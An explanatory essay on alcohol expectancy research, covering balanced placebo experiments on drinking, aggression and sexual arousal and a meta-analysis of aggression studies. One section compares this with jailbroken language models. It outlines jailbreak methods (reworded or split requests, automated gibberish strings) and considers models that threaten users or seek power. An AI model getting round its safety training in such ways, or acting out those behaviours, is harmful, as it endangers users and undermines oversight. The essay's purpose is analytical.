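# Alcohol expectancy, the cultural rules of drunken behaviour, and whether jailbroken AI models follow a learned script

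## The question: does drinking release behaviour or cue it?

People who have been drinking often do things they would not do sober. They pick fights, make passes, weep, or tell a friend what they really think of him. The usual explanation is that alcohol is a disinhibitor, a substance that loosens people's restraints on their impulses. *Alcohol and Disinhibition* (Room and Collins, 1983) contains the proceedings of a conference on whether that explanation is true. In the introduction, the sociologist Robin Room quotes the physiological account people commonly give, that alcohol "depresses the higher centers of the brain". He calls this pseudo-scientific, but people use the belief in disinhibition to excuse drunken behaviour. A friend says it was just the alcohol talking. A defendant in Abscam, an FBI bribery sting, explained that he had been drinking big glasses of "FBI bourbon". Courts often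 treat drunkenness as a partial excuse even for homicide.

The rival view is that drinkers act out what their society has taught them drunkenness is like. Its supporters start from the fact that drunken conduct varies widely. Moss et al. (2016) point out that alcohol is not linked to any particular behaviour in everyone, or consistently in the same person over time, and they credit the most vivid demonstration to Craig MacAndrew and Robert Edgerton's 1969 anthropological work. The variation is in drunken comportment, meaning how people behave towards others when drunk, as distinct from clumsiness or slurred speech. Hardly anyone disputes that alcohol itself causes the clumsiness, but people disagree about whether it also causes the fights and sexual advances.

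An alcohol expectancy is a person's belief about what alcohol does to behaviour, mood or ability. Experience shapes these beliefs but cannot be their only source, because children and adolescents hold them well before they first drink, as *Approaching Avoidance*, an article on craving, notes. Researchers measure expectancies with questionnaires. *Social epidemiology of early adolescent alcohol expectancies* (2023) used a short version for adolescents, with seven statements that respondents rate from 1 to 5. One is that alcohol can help a person get along with others by making people want to have fun together. Another is that it can hurt how a person gets along with others by making people mean. A respondent can sensibly agree with both, which suggests that a person can hold several distinct beliefs about what alcohol does.

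### Three accounts of drunken misconduct

The disinhibition account claims that alcohol weakens a restraint, and that the restraint was holding back an existing impulse. The second claim leads people to treat a drunken insult as a confession.

Harry Levine, another sociologist at the conference, drew on the physician Jonathan Miller to trace the brain science behind this account to the nineteenth-century English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson. Jackson pictured the nervous system as a stack of layers, with the newest and most civilised on top, and held that disease removes the top layer and releases the ones below. His evidence included patients who had lost most of their speech but swore more than before. An old New York Health Department bulletin similarly described civilised man as "the brute animal plus the brain development" and said that alcohol blocks out the brain development and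 leaves the brute animal. Levine put the idea to several scientists. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway remarked that if drink really returned people to an earlier nervous system, they ought to feel reptilian. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called the idea silly, because the older parts of the brain kept evolving along with the newer ones.

That rules out Jackson's layers, but not disinhibition as a claim about behaviour. Stephen Woods and James Mansfield, who reviewed the pharmacology for Room and Collins, were more guarded. They wrote that alcohol spreads through the whole brain within minutes and alters the working of nerve cells in virtually every region. They knew of no evidence that cells in the cortex, the supposed seat of restraint, are especially sensitive to it, but they thought it might act on the cortex indirectly, through a brainstem network that governs arousal. Some loss of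 restraint does show up in the laboratory. *Fluctuating Disinhibition*, a paper on alcohol and other substance use disorders, reports that moderate to large doses (0.4 to 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight) impair inhibitory control, even at levels too low to disturb general coordination. In one test, participants had to respond to one signal and hold back at another, and after 0.65 grams per kilogram they more often responded when they should have held back. This is fair evidence for the first claim of the disinhibition account, but it gives little support to the second, because pressing a key by mistake doesn't reveal a hidden wish.

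According to the script account, drinkers act out a learned idea of how drunk people behave. On this view, alcohol does change how people feel, but the feeling is what Room calls "an empty vessel of altered consciousness", which culture, circumstance and personality fill. Drinkers need not be pretending. Alan Lang, a psychologist who reviewed the experiments for the same volume, stressed that a learned reaction to drinking can be as real and automatic as a physiological one.

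Lang also described a more calculated reason to misbehave while drinking, which is that other people forgive a drunk person more readily. He played the conference a B.B. King record on which the singer excuses last week's bad behaviour by saying he was high. This strand of the script account requires only that drinkers expect others to believe alcohol changes people, while the first strand requires drinkers to believe it themselves.

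On the impairment account, alcohol degrades attention and self-control, but the resulting behaviour neither reveals a motive nor follows a script. The best-known version is alcohol myopia, which Claude Steele and Robert Josephs proposed in 1990 and Giancola, Josephs and colleagues developed further in *Alcohol Myopia Revisited* (2010). According to this theory, alcohol narrows attention to the most prominent cues, so a drinker may lash out when the most prominent cue is a provocation and behave more carefully than a sober person when it is a warning. *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment* describes a study in which drunk participants were more aggressive than sober ones when an electric shock held their attention and less aggressive when a task distracted them from it.

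### What each account predicts

The accounts come apart in cases where belief and alcohol do not go together, and in comparisons between societies.

| Account | A person who wrongly believes they have drunk | A person who has drunk without knowing it | Two societies that drink the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition | Behaves as when sober, since nothing has weakened the restraint | Shows the released impulses, like any other drinker | Similar misconduct in both |
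| Script | Behaves as drunk people are supposed to behave | Behaves as when sober, apart from clumsiness | Different misconduct, in line with what each society teaches |
| Impairment | Behaves as when sober | Shows poorer attention and self-control; conduct depends on the most prominent cue | Similar lapses of attention; conduct differs where the cues differ |

Psychologists can produce the first two situations in a laboratory with the balanced placebo design, which independently varies whether participants are told they are drinking alcohol and whether they actually are. Researchers need ethnography and history to study the third.

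These predictions are not quite as firm as a table makes them look. For the last column, a defender of the disinhibition account can reply that societies restrain different impulses, so removing the restraint releases different behaviour. Woods and Mansfield also raised the possibility that populations differ genetically in the receptors on their nerve cells. If alcohol acts through such receptors, a difference between two peoples could be biological rather than taught. Both replies are weaker when a single population's drunken conduct changes within a few generations, or when one person is quarrelsome in one bar and affectionate in another.

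The condition in the middle column, where people drink alcohol without believing they have, can be tested cleanly only at fairly low doses. People who drink enough will notice the alcohol, and the test then no longer separates its effects from those of belief.

The disinhibition and impairment accounts also make the same prediction about a person who has drunk nothing, but a change of surroundings can distinguish them. *Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use* (MacDonald, Fong and colleagues, 2000) explains that disinhibition predicts that intoxicated people will take risks whatever the cues around them, while alcohol myopia predicts that the cues determine whether they do.

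Both accounts could be partly right. In *Harmful Alcohol Use*, a review of alcohol's social harms, Gmel and Rehm (2003) concluded that the drug and the expectancy may well interact to encourage aggression, but that even together they do not produce it without other factors. It is probably better to ask how much of drunken behaviour each account explains, and at what dose.

### Measuring the dose and the effect

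Blood alcohol concentration is the number of grams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, written as a percentage. At 0.05 percent, a person with five litres of blood has 2.5 grams of alcohol in it. According to Lang, about two drinks in an hour are enough to bring someone of average size to 0.04 percent. Weight, body fat, food in the stomach and the speed of a person's metabolism also affect the figure, so careful experimenters measure it directly. Lang cites evidence that alcohol stimulates at low concentrations and sedates at higher ones, and that at the same concentration, people do worse on mental tests when it is rising than when it is falling.

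The conclusions we can draw from an experiment depend on how much its participants drank. According to Gmel and Rehm, alcohol impairs thinking and coordination from a blood alcohol level of around 0.05 percent. They also report average levels for people convicted of violent crimes, estimated from the offenders' own accounts of their drinking. These range from 0.18 percent among those on probation to about 0.28 percent among state prisoners. The estimates are rough, and the police may catch drunk offenders more easily than sober ones. But several of the experiments that Lang reviewed took participants only to 0.04 or 0.05 percent. Even if alcohol makes no difference at that level, it may make one at four times that level.

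To compare studies that measure different things, researchers use the effect size d, the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores around their average):

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two averages and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose participants choose the strength of a shock to give an opponent, from 1 to 10. The average is 5.5 among those who believe they have drunk alcohol and 4.5 among those who believe they have not, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Then d is (5.5 − 4.5) / 2, or 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

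The two groups still overlap heavily with a medium effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group chooses a stronger shock than about 69 percent of the second group. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the first group would have chosen the stronger shock about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

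### Language models and the parallel question

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build one in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous quantity of writing and learns to predict what comes next. Whenever a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the numerical strengths of its internal connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, says that this stage takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever document it receives.

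To continue a document well, a language model often needs some understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. A persona is a character whose speech and behaviour a model can produce in this way, and it is distinct from the model itself. A short companion piece of the same name from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares a persona to Hamlet, whose psychology people discuss without supposing that he exists.

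Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies become more accurate and helpful. They use worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They also aim to make the model refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon.

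A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use ordinary language, with the user rewording the request or splitting it into steps that each look harmless. Others are strings of near-gibberish that researchers find by automated search. Marks and colleagues compare the effect of such a string to changing how a character in a story behaves by "intoxicating the story's author".

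The same question arises when a jailbroken model threatens its user or talks of wanting power. On the disinhibition account, the model already had those tendencies, post-training suppressed them, and the jailbreak removed the restraint. On the script account, the model learned from text full of machines that turn on people (Anthropic mentions HAL 9000 and the Terminator), and the jailbreak cues it to play that role. This is close to the persona selection model, the proposal that post-training picks out and refines one of the many characters that pretraining made available. On the impairment account, the strange input disrupts the computation, and the bad output reflects neither a motive nor a role. The comparison with drinkers is loose in one respect, because a drinker has a body, with hungers and fears that nobody had to teach, whereas all of a model's tendencies come from training, much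 of it on human writing. It therefore takes some care to define what would count as an unscripted impulse in a model.

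## Experiments that separate believing from drinking

An ordinary drug trial compares people who take a drug with people who take an inert placebo. Researchers tell both groups the same thing about what they are taking, so any difference between them should come from the drug. Alcohol researchers still often use this design. *Men and women, alcohol and aggression* describes an experiment in which 526 social drinkers had either alcohol or a placebo and then set electric shocks for a fictitious opponent. Neuroscience News' *How Alcohol Increases Pain Tolerance, and Aggression* covers two more experiments that compared alcohol with a placebo, one with 543 people and one with 327.

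Such a trial can show what alcohol adds once people think they are drinking it, but not what the belief does by itself, because both groups hold it. If the belief raises everybody's aggression score by one point, both averages rise by one point and the difference between them stays the same. Telling everyone that the drink contains no drug doesn't reveal the belief's effect either, because then nobody holds the belief. To measure that effect, an experimenter needs to compare people who have drunk the same thing but believe different things about it.

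The balanced placebo design provides them. The experimenter tells half the participants that they are drinking alcohol and the other half that they are not, and then gives alcohol to half of each. That makes four groups:

- the alcohol group (told alcohol, given alcohol)
- the placebo group (told alcohol, given none)
- the antiplacebo group (told no alcohol, given some)
- the control group (told no alcohol, given none)

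Lang credits the idea to Ross and colleagues, who crossed instructions with drugs in this way in 1962. According to *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005), researchers have since used it with amphetamine, caffeine, nicotine and the active ingredient of cannabis. Miller and colleagues see two advantages over a conventional trial. The design measures the drug's effect apart from expectation, and the two groups that are told the truth resemble ordinary life, where people usually know what they are taking.

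A balanced placebo experiment requires researchers to lie to two of its four groups about what they are getting. In a conventional blind trial, participants know that they will get either the drug or the placebo, and researchers only withhold which. Miller and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried the balanced placebo design on patients, and they proposed that researchers should at least warn volunteers that some of them will be misled. They also noted that most participants in deceptive psychology experiments are psychology undergraduates, who often know that psychologists deceive participants. This makes the deception less troubling ethically, but it could also undermine the experiment, which only works if participants believe what they are told.

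### How to disguise a drink

The antiplacebo group is the hardest to arrange because its members must drink alcohol without tasting it. In pilot tests, the psychologist Alan Marlatt and his colleagues found that people could not reliably tell a mixture of one part vodka to five parts tonic water from tonic alone. Most later experimenters used the same recipe, though a few used beer and "near beer", which has almost no alcohol.

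In a typical session, as Lang describes it, participants arrive having eaten nothing for at least four hours. They sign a consent form saying that the drinks may contain alcohol, so at this point everyone thinks they might get some. An assistant then tosses a coin, or does something similar, supposedly to decide who drinks what. In fact, the researchers have already assigned the drinks at random, and the assistant rigs the toss to match.

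A breath test confirms that the participant starts sober. Then the assistant brings a tray of commercial vodka and tonic bottles and mixes the drinks in full view. If the participant's weight calls for 600 millilitres, the assistant measures 100 from the vodka bottle and 500 from the tonic bottles for someone in a told-alcohol group, or all 600 from the tonic bottles for someone in a told-tonic group.

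If the participant is to receive alcohol, every bottle on the tray contains the same one-to-five mixture, whatever its label. If not, every bottle contains tonic, and the tonic in the vodka bottles has gone flat so that it looks like vodka. The assistant can therefore pour from the bottles that match what the participant has been told, without changing whether the drink contains alcohol. A squirt of lime helps to cover the taste.

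After the drink, participants wait for the alcohol to reach the blood. Lang recommended giving them a television or a newspaper so that they wouldn't examine how they felt. Some experimenters also gave another breath test and announced a false reading that matched what participants had been told. The person who then measures a participant's behaviour doesn't know which group the participant is in. The researchers wait until the end to ask participants how drunk they felt and how much alcohol they thought they had drunk, and to explain the deception. They keep anyone who has had alcohol until it is safe to leave.

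Asking participants at the end what they think they drank is important because the disguise can fail. In *The balanced placebo design*, Lyvers and Maltzman describe a group who were given alcohol but told it was plain tonic. The participants' own ratings showed that the alcohol had overridden the instruction, even though their blood alcohol level peaked at only 0.05 percent.

### The taste test and its arithmetic

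Marlatt, Demming and Reid brought the design to alcohol research in 1973, to test a belief about alcoholism. *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (Miller, 1995), a commentary on their experiment, says the prevailing view at the time was that alcoholism was a disease whose chief symptom, loss of control, had a physical cause. Any alcohol in an alcoholic's body was thought to set off an automatic reaction that left him unable to stop drinking. A few people doubted this, including E. M. Jellinek, who wrote *The Disease Concept of Alcoholism*.

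If the theory is right, ethanol should affect an alcoholic's drinking in the same way whether or not he knows he has had any. Marlatt and his colleagues recruited 32 male alcoholics who were still drinking and 32 male social drinkers, and assigned eight men from each set to each of the four groups. They asked the men to compare three drinks by rating them on words such as "sweet" and "strong", but this was a pretext for measuring how much each man would drink when he thought nobody was interested in the quantity.

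These are the averages for the alcoholics, in fluid ounces (an ounce is about 30 millilitres):

| | Given vodka and tonic | Given tonic only |
|---|---|---|
| Told vodka and tonic | 22.13 (alcohol group) | 23.87 (placebo group) |
| Told tonic only | 10.25 (antiplacebo group) | 10.94 (control group) |

The belief effect is the average of the two told-alcohol groups minus the average of the two told-tonic groups. Each side of the subtraction includes one group that had alcohol and one that had none, so the drug itself cancels out:

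$$\text{Belief} = \frac{22.13 + 23.87}{2} - \frac{10.25 + 10.94}{2} = 23.0 - 10.6 = 12.4$$

The drug effect uses the same four numbers, but pairs them by what was in the glass:

$$\text{Drug} = \frac{22.13 + 10.25}{2} - \frac{23.87 + 10.94}{2} = 16.2 - 17.4 = -1.2$$

There is a third way to pair them. The interaction is the average of the two groups who heard the truth minus the average of the two who heard a lie:

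$$\text{Interaction} = \frac{22.13 + 10.94}{2} - \frac{23.87 + 10.25}{2} = 16.5 - 17.1 = -0.5$$

(The last figure comes from the unrounded averages.) An interaction means that the drug's effect depends on the belief. Here the alcohol lowered consumption by 1.74 ounces among men who thought they were drinking it and by 0.69 among men who didn't, which is hardly a difference. Janet Polivy and Peter Herman found a more interesting case in 1976, when they gave women alcohol or a soft drink, labelled either as alcohol or as vitamin C, then let them eat ice cream. Dieters ate the most when they had alcohol labelled as alcohol, and women who were not dieting ate the least in that condition. Neither the drug nor the label alone would account for that. However, Polivy and Herman did not check whether the women had believed the labels.

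The alcoholics drank more than twice as much when they thought there was vodka in the glass, and the vodka itself made no reliable difference. The social drinkers showed the same pattern less strongly, averaging about 14.5 ounces when told the drink contained alcohol and 7.6 when told it was tonic.

The antiplacebo group provided the strongest evidence against the theory that one drink sets off uncontrollable drinking. Their 10.25 ounces were one-sixth vodka, so these alcoholics had drunk about 1.7 ounces of it, slightly more than an American bar measure. Yet they stopped at about the same point as the men who expected and received plain tonic, and the men who drank the most had been given no alcohol.

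This is good evidence against a chemical trigger, at least at that dose. It's much weaker evidence that an alcoholic can safely have a drink, because outside a laboratory he knows he is having one. For some people, one drink might still lead to many because they know they are drinking, rather than because of the ethanol. Miller reports that the finding held up in a direct replication with dependent drinkers, but that Stockwell and colleagues (1982) found that alcohol itself predicted craving in severely dependent people.

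The experiment is also poor evidence that drunken conduct follows a learned script, though people often cite it as the beginning of that research. Someone who likes vodka will drink more of a free drink if he thinks it is vodka than if he thinks it is tonic water, even if he has no learned idea of how drunk people behave. To test the script account, experimenters had to look at what people did to each other after the drinks.

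### Aggression after a real or imagined drink

Researchers had recently reported that alcohol makes men aggressive. Richard Boyatzis filmed men at four-hour parties and found more aggression, mostly verbal, when the drinks were alcoholic. Taylor and Gammon (1975) had 40 men compete against an opponent in a test of reaction speed in which the winner of each round gave the loser an electric shock. Men given enough bourbon or vodka to reach a predicted blood alcohol level of 0.09 percent chose stronger shocks than men given a dose meant to produce 0.03 percent. Taylor took this to mean that alcohol releases aggression through its action on the body.

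Lang, Goeckner, Adesso and Marlatt (1975) objected that none of the participants in these studies had drunk alcohol while believing they had not. They recruited 96 men who were heavy social drinkers, because such men would have had plenty of opportunity to learn what drinking is supposed to do. They provoked half the men in each of the four groups of the balanced placebo design, which made eight conditions of twelve men each. The men who were given alcohol reached a measured alcohol level of 0.10 percent, well above the level in most experiments of this kind.

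After the drinks, each man worked on a difficult test of hand-eye coordination beside an accomplice of the experimenters, who posed as another participant. The accomplice insulted half the men about their performance, and with the rest he was neutral or mildly friendly and commiserated about how hard the task was. Each man then took part in a supposed teaching exercise, in which he chose the strength and length of the electric shocks he gave the accomplice. The shocks were fake, but the men thought they were real. The accomplice did not know who had drunk what.

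Men who thought they had drunk alcohol gave stronger and longer shocks than men who thought they had drunk tonic, whatever was in their glasses. The alcohol itself had no reliable effect. The insults also raised the shocks, but by about the same amount in all four groups. Lang had wondered whether insults would affect intoxicated men more, because some animal studies suggested that intoxicated animals fix on a provocation and overlook reasons for caution. He found no sign of this, but with only 24 men in each combination of drink and provocation, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

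Lang and his colleagues included a simple reaction-time test to check whether the men were just behaving as they thought the experimenters wanted. People generally know that alcohol slows reactions, so an obliging participant who thought he was drunk should have slowed down. But the men's reactions were slower if they had really drunk alcohol, and what they believed they had drunk made no difference.

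That test was a minor part of the experiment, but it shows that the dose was strong enough to affect the men, so weak drinks don't explain why the alcohol itself had no effect on the shocks. It doesn't quite rule out that the men were trying to please the experimenter, since they might have been willing to look fierce but not to look slow. Lang explained the difference in a rather similar way, arguing that people get something out of being aggressive when they have an excuse, but nothing out of doing badly on a test.

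The sociologist Kai Pernanen, commenting on Lang's review at the conference where Lang presented it, said he had "gotten more than I had bargained for". He had long believed that culture and circumstances shape drunken behaviour, but he had expected them to work together with the alcohol, and the experiments seemed to leave no role for alcohol.

Pernanen also found a flaw in the way Lang dismissed the earlier work. An experiment that tells everyone they are drinking alcohol, but gives some of them a placebo, is one half of a balanced placebo experiment. Leaving out the other half, in which people are told they are drinking tonic, does not invalidate the comparison between alcohol and placebo. Zeichner and Pihl (1979) gave 72 men alcohol (to a blood level of 0.09 percent), a placebo or nothing, and the men who had alcohol were more aggressive than either of the other groups. But in Lang's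 experiment, the same comparison at almost the same blood level showed no difference.

Lang replied that he had chosen heavy drinkers, who might have different expectations. This is possible, but it is a guess. A defender of the script account could add that a man who has drunk alcohol feels drunker than one who has drunk only tonic, and so believes more firmly that he has been drinking, even though both were told the same thing. If so, comparing alcohol with placebo may partly measure a difference in belief. By the same argument, though, Lang's alcohol and placebo groups should have differed, but they did not.

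### Sexual arousal

A result from Wilson and Lawson (1976) attracted a lot of attention because an erection is harder to fake than a slightly harder press of a button. They assigned male social drinkers to the four conditions, and those given alcohol reached an average blood alcohol level of 0.04 percent. The men watched heterosexual and homosexual erotic films while an instrument recorded changes in penis size. Those who believed they had drunk alcohol became more aroused during both films. Actually drinking alcohol made no significant difference.

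Studies with a range of doses had found that the more alcohol men had in their blood, the weaker their erections were. Alcohol is reputed to do the opposite, and at this low dose the men's arousal matched its reputation rather than its physical effect. Neither the disinhibition account nor the impairment account predicts extra arousal in men who had drunk only tonic water.

Lang and colleagues (1980) then asked whom the belief affects. They sorted men by how guilty they felt about sex, gave them the usual drinks with the usual claims about what was in them, and secretly timed how long they looked at erotic slides. Most of the men looked longer at the more explicit slides whatever they thought they had drunk, but those with a lot of sexual guilt did so only if they thought they had drunk alcohol. This looks very much like the guiltier men using alcohol as an excuse. When Lansky and Wilson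 ran a similar experiment, the belief again raised arousal only in the guiltier men, but the difference in viewing times did not reappear.

Other results fit less well. Wilson and Lawson repeated their experiment with women in 1978 and found that belief had no effect on physical arousal, while alcohol reduced it. In a pair of studies on social anxiety, men who thought they had been drinking were less nervous about making a good impression on a woman, but women who thought they had been drinking showed more signs of anxiety in the equivalent situation. The experimenters suggested that women may associate drink with being vulnerable around strange men. That is plausible, and consistent with the script account if men and women learn different scripts. But if experimenters infer the script only after seeing the result, the account can explain almost any result.

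Ron Roizen, another participant in the conference, pointed out that a balanced placebo experiment changes whether people think they have had alcohol, but not what they think alcohol does. The early experimenters seldom measured this second belief systematically. The script account depends on both beliefs, because a man who thinks he is drunk but also thinks that drink makes people sleepy has no reason to give anyone a stronger shock. In the same year as Wilson and Lawson's experiment, Briddell and Wilson tried to change the second belief directly by telling some men that alcohol would increase their arousal and others that it would reduce it, but this made no difference. Lang interpreted this to mean that a few sentences from an experimenter cannot displace what a man has believed for years. That may be right, but it means the evidence linking these men's arousal to any particular alcohol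 expectancy was indirect.

The main finding also did not always replicate. Hall (1985), in *Alcohol and Male Sexual Arousal*, used the balanced placebo design to test 40 male social drinkers with erotic audiotapes, at a peak blood alcohol of about 0.035 percent. Neither drinking alcohol nor believing they had drunk it changed the men's erections. They reported feeling more aroused while their blood alcohol was rising, regardless of what they believed they had drunk.

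One failure to find the belief effect in a study this small doesn't settle much. With 20 men on each side of the comparison, a test at the usual threshold detects a medium effect (d = 0.5) only about one time in three. The failure does show that the belief effect wasn't large enough for every competent experimenter to find it.

### Where the conclusions outran the data

By the early 1980s, the experimenters were confident that alcohol did not directly disinhibit social behaviour. Lang wrote that theories claiming it did had been "embarrassed by the available evidence". He thought that what looked like disinhibition, at least in men, came mainly from believing they had been drinking. He favoured the explanation that drinkers count on being forgiven, though he allowed that much of this could be habit rather than calculation.

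Several experiments found that men behaved differently after an alcohol-free drink they believed was alcoholic, and that the differences were in the direction popular belief would predict. In one, Vuchinich and colleagues found that people who thought they had been drinking alcohol laughed more at comedy recordings. Alcohol therefore can't be necessary for every change that people attribute to it.

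The further claim that alcohol itself contributes little or nothing is much less secure. It rests on experiments that found no drug effect, many of which were too small to detect a modest one. Lang's aggression study was large for its time, with 48 men given alcohol and 48 given none, but an experiment of that size would detect a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations only about three times in ten. Most of the time the result would not be significant, which a reader could easily take to mean that alcohol made no difference. Pooling many experiments is a better way to detect effects of this size, and Bushman and Cooper (1990) later combined 30 in *Effects of Alcohol on Human Aggression*.

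Dose is an even bigger problem. Most of the belief effects come from experiments at 0.03 to 0.05 percent, far below the levels common in violent crime. Juha Partanen asked Lang whether anyone had run a balanced placebo experiment well above 0.10 percent, and Lang said that nobody had. Even below that level, alcohol itself sometimes had an effect at higher doses. Levenson and colleagues (1980) took men to 0.09 percent and threatened them either with an electric shock or with having their speech and appearance judged. Alcohol dampened the men's physical and emotional reactions to the threat, while believing they had drunk it had no effect. A man who is less afraid of the consequences may well be more willing to start a fight, so this is the kind of drug effect that Lang's conclusion played down. *Alcohol and Erectile Response* also reports that a target level of 0.10 percent reduced men's peak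 erections.

Lang suggested that Levenson's higher dose may have made participants who were told they had tonic realise they were drinking alcohol. This is fair, but it does little to support his case, because it leaves the question open for the drunkest people. His best reply is that his own aggression study had found a strong belief effect at 0.10 percent. That reply depends heavily on one experiment with 96 men, and on how fully the 24 who were told their alcohol was tonic believed it.

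Lang was also too quick to set aside impairment. He argued that a theory based on poorer thinking cannot explain belief effects, because they occur in people with no alcohol in their blood. Impairment is therefore not the whole explanation, but it may still affect how people behave when they really drink, and the experiments found plenty of it in slower reactions and worse memory.

Lang stated most of these reservations himself. He wrote that not all the data were in, that hardly any of the experiments involved two people freely interacting, and that a shock button is only a rough indicator of aggression. Other people tended to leave these reservations out when they summarised the work. Miller wrote in 1995 that dozens of studies had shown that the expectation of alcohol, not its presence, influences aggression, humour, sexual arousal and anxiety. He did not mention the women, whose arousal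 fell with real alcohol, or the men at 0.09 percent.

Lang wanted the law, and people in general, to stop making allowances for drunken misconduct, and as a first step he wanted to tell the public how much of it comes from belief. Experiments on men who had had two drinks are a weak basis for deciding how much control someone has after ten, though there may be good reasons to hold drunk people responsible. Lang himself said that people tend not to believe an experimenter who tells them alcohol will do something they don't already expect, which is a reason to doubt that telling the public would achieve much.

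Demonstrations had worked better for Marlatt. He described a man who always drank a couple of beers very quickly after work and was sure he needed them to relax. Marlatt gave him near beer instead, without telling him, and asked how he felt. The man said he felt very relaxed, and Marlatt then told him what he had been drinking.

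## What the experiments show when they are pooled

Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many experiments, can detect modest effects that small experiments miss. The reviewer converts each result into an effect size, d, and averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to larger experiments. The average usually comes with a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, the experiments have not reliably shown an effect, although there may still be one. Pooling can't correct a mistake that most of the experiments share.

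Hull and Bond (1986), in *Social and Behavioral Consequences of Alcohol Consumption and Expectancy*, pooled 34 articles that used the balanced placebo design. They found that people who believed they had been drinking felt different and behaved differently towards others, but the belief had little effect on their coordination. Alcohol itself reliably affected non-social performance, while its effects on social behaviour were mixed.

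According to *Bibi ergo sum* (Christiansen, Townsend and colleagues, 2017), Hull and Bond argued that believing they are drunk may give people an excuse not to hold back. This would explain the pattern fairly well, and it resembles Lang's explanation of why belief affected the shocks in his experiment but not the reaction times.

According to Bushman and Cooper, Hull and Bond concluded that alcohol increased aggression but the belief that one had drunk it did not. This is unexpected if the belief works by giving people an excuse, because few behaviours need an excuse more than aggression. Only five of the 34 articles dealt with aggression, and their results differed widely, so the conclusion needed checking against more experiments.

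### Four comparisons that do not add up

Bushman and Cooper searched three databases and asked researchers for unpublished work. They kept experiments that measured aggressive behaviour and left out those that only asked people how hostile they felt. Their main analysis covered 30 experiments in which both the participants and the targets of the aggression were men. The participants were social drinkers who reported having fewer than 20 drinks a week. Bushman and Cooper excluded four extremely high values, all from two experiments by Zeichner and Pihl, including the 1979 experiment described earlier.

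The table gives the average effect sizes, with confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean that the group named first was more aggressive.

| Comparison | All experiments | Experiments with alcohol, placebo and control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol against control | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.33) |
| Alcohol against placebo | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.48) |
| Placebo against control | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.29) | −0.10 (−0.31 to 0.12) |
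| Antiplacebo against control | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.29) | 0.06 (−0.17 to 0.29) |

The comparison between alcohol and control is the closest to everyday life. Its effect size of 0.25 means the average man in the alcohol group was more aggressive than about 60 percent of the control group. The effect size for alcohol against placebo was 0.61, which means he was more aggressive than about 73 percent of the placebo group.

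These two results are hard to reconcile. The gap between the alcohol and control groups should equal the gap between alcohol and placebo plus the gap between placebo and control:

$$(A - C) = (A - P) + (P - C)$$

The right-hand side is 0.61 + 0.10 = 0.71, but the measured gap on the left is only 0.25. For the two sides to be equal, men who wrongly believed they had drunk alcohol would have to be 0.36 standard deviations *less* aggressive than men who knew they were sober. In the full set of experiments, they were slightly more aggressive.

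This is because the averages come from different experiments. Twenty-four experiments compared alcohol with a placebo, but only six compared a placebo with a control. Most of the experiments behind the 0.61 had no control group. The positive figure for placebo against control depended heavily on two very large effects from a single study (Alioto, 1974) in which nobody received alcohol.

In the experiments that ran all three groups, 0.26 − 0.10 gives 0.16, close to the measured gap of 0.11 between alcohol and control. However, the measured gap is no longer reliably different from zero. Bushman and Cooper concluded that alcohol "does indeed cause aggressive behavior" and considered alcohol against control the best estimate of its effect. Their estimate is clearly positive only because it includes experiments without a placebo group.

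They also gave separate averages for the experiments that used the full balanced placebo design. If the control group counts as zero, the alcohol group comes out at 0.14, the antiplacebo group at 0.06 and the placebo group at −0.13. The method used earlier for Marlatt's taste test then gives a rough estimate of each effect:

$$\text{Belief} = \frac{0.14 - 0.13}{2} - \frac{0.06 + 0}{2} \approx -0.03$$

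$$\text{Drug} = \frac{0.14 + 0.06}{2} - \frac{-0.13 + 0}{2} \approx 0.17$$

In these experiments, drinking alcohol had a small effect on aggression, and believing that one had drunk it had almost none. Lang and his colleagues had found the reverse in 1975.

### Neither belief nor unnoticed alcohol was enough

The disinhibition account and the script account both get weak support from the comparisons that should favour them most. Men who had unknowingly drunk alcohol were only 0.06 standard deviations more aggressive than the control group, which Bushman and Cooper saw as little support for a direct effect of the drug. Men who wrongly thought they had drunk alcohol were only 0.10 standard deviations more aggressive, and that figure includes Alioto's result.

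Bushman and Cooper suggested that aggression may require both the drug and the belief. A supporter of the script account could accept this. Perhaps a man starts to act drunk when he feels light-headed and knows why, and being told by an assistant that his glass contains vodka is not enough without the feeling. This theory is weaker than the one Lang defended because it makes alcohol a necessary part of the cue.

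Bushman and Cooper also raise the possibility, taken from Taylor and Leonard, that the deception failed. A man who feels drunk after a glass of "tonic" may suspect a trick and start to watch his behaviour, and so may a man who was promised vodka and feels nothing. In most of the experiments where participants were asked about their drinks, their answers depended partly on what the drinks really contained. If suspicion made participants careful, both comparisons understate the true effects.

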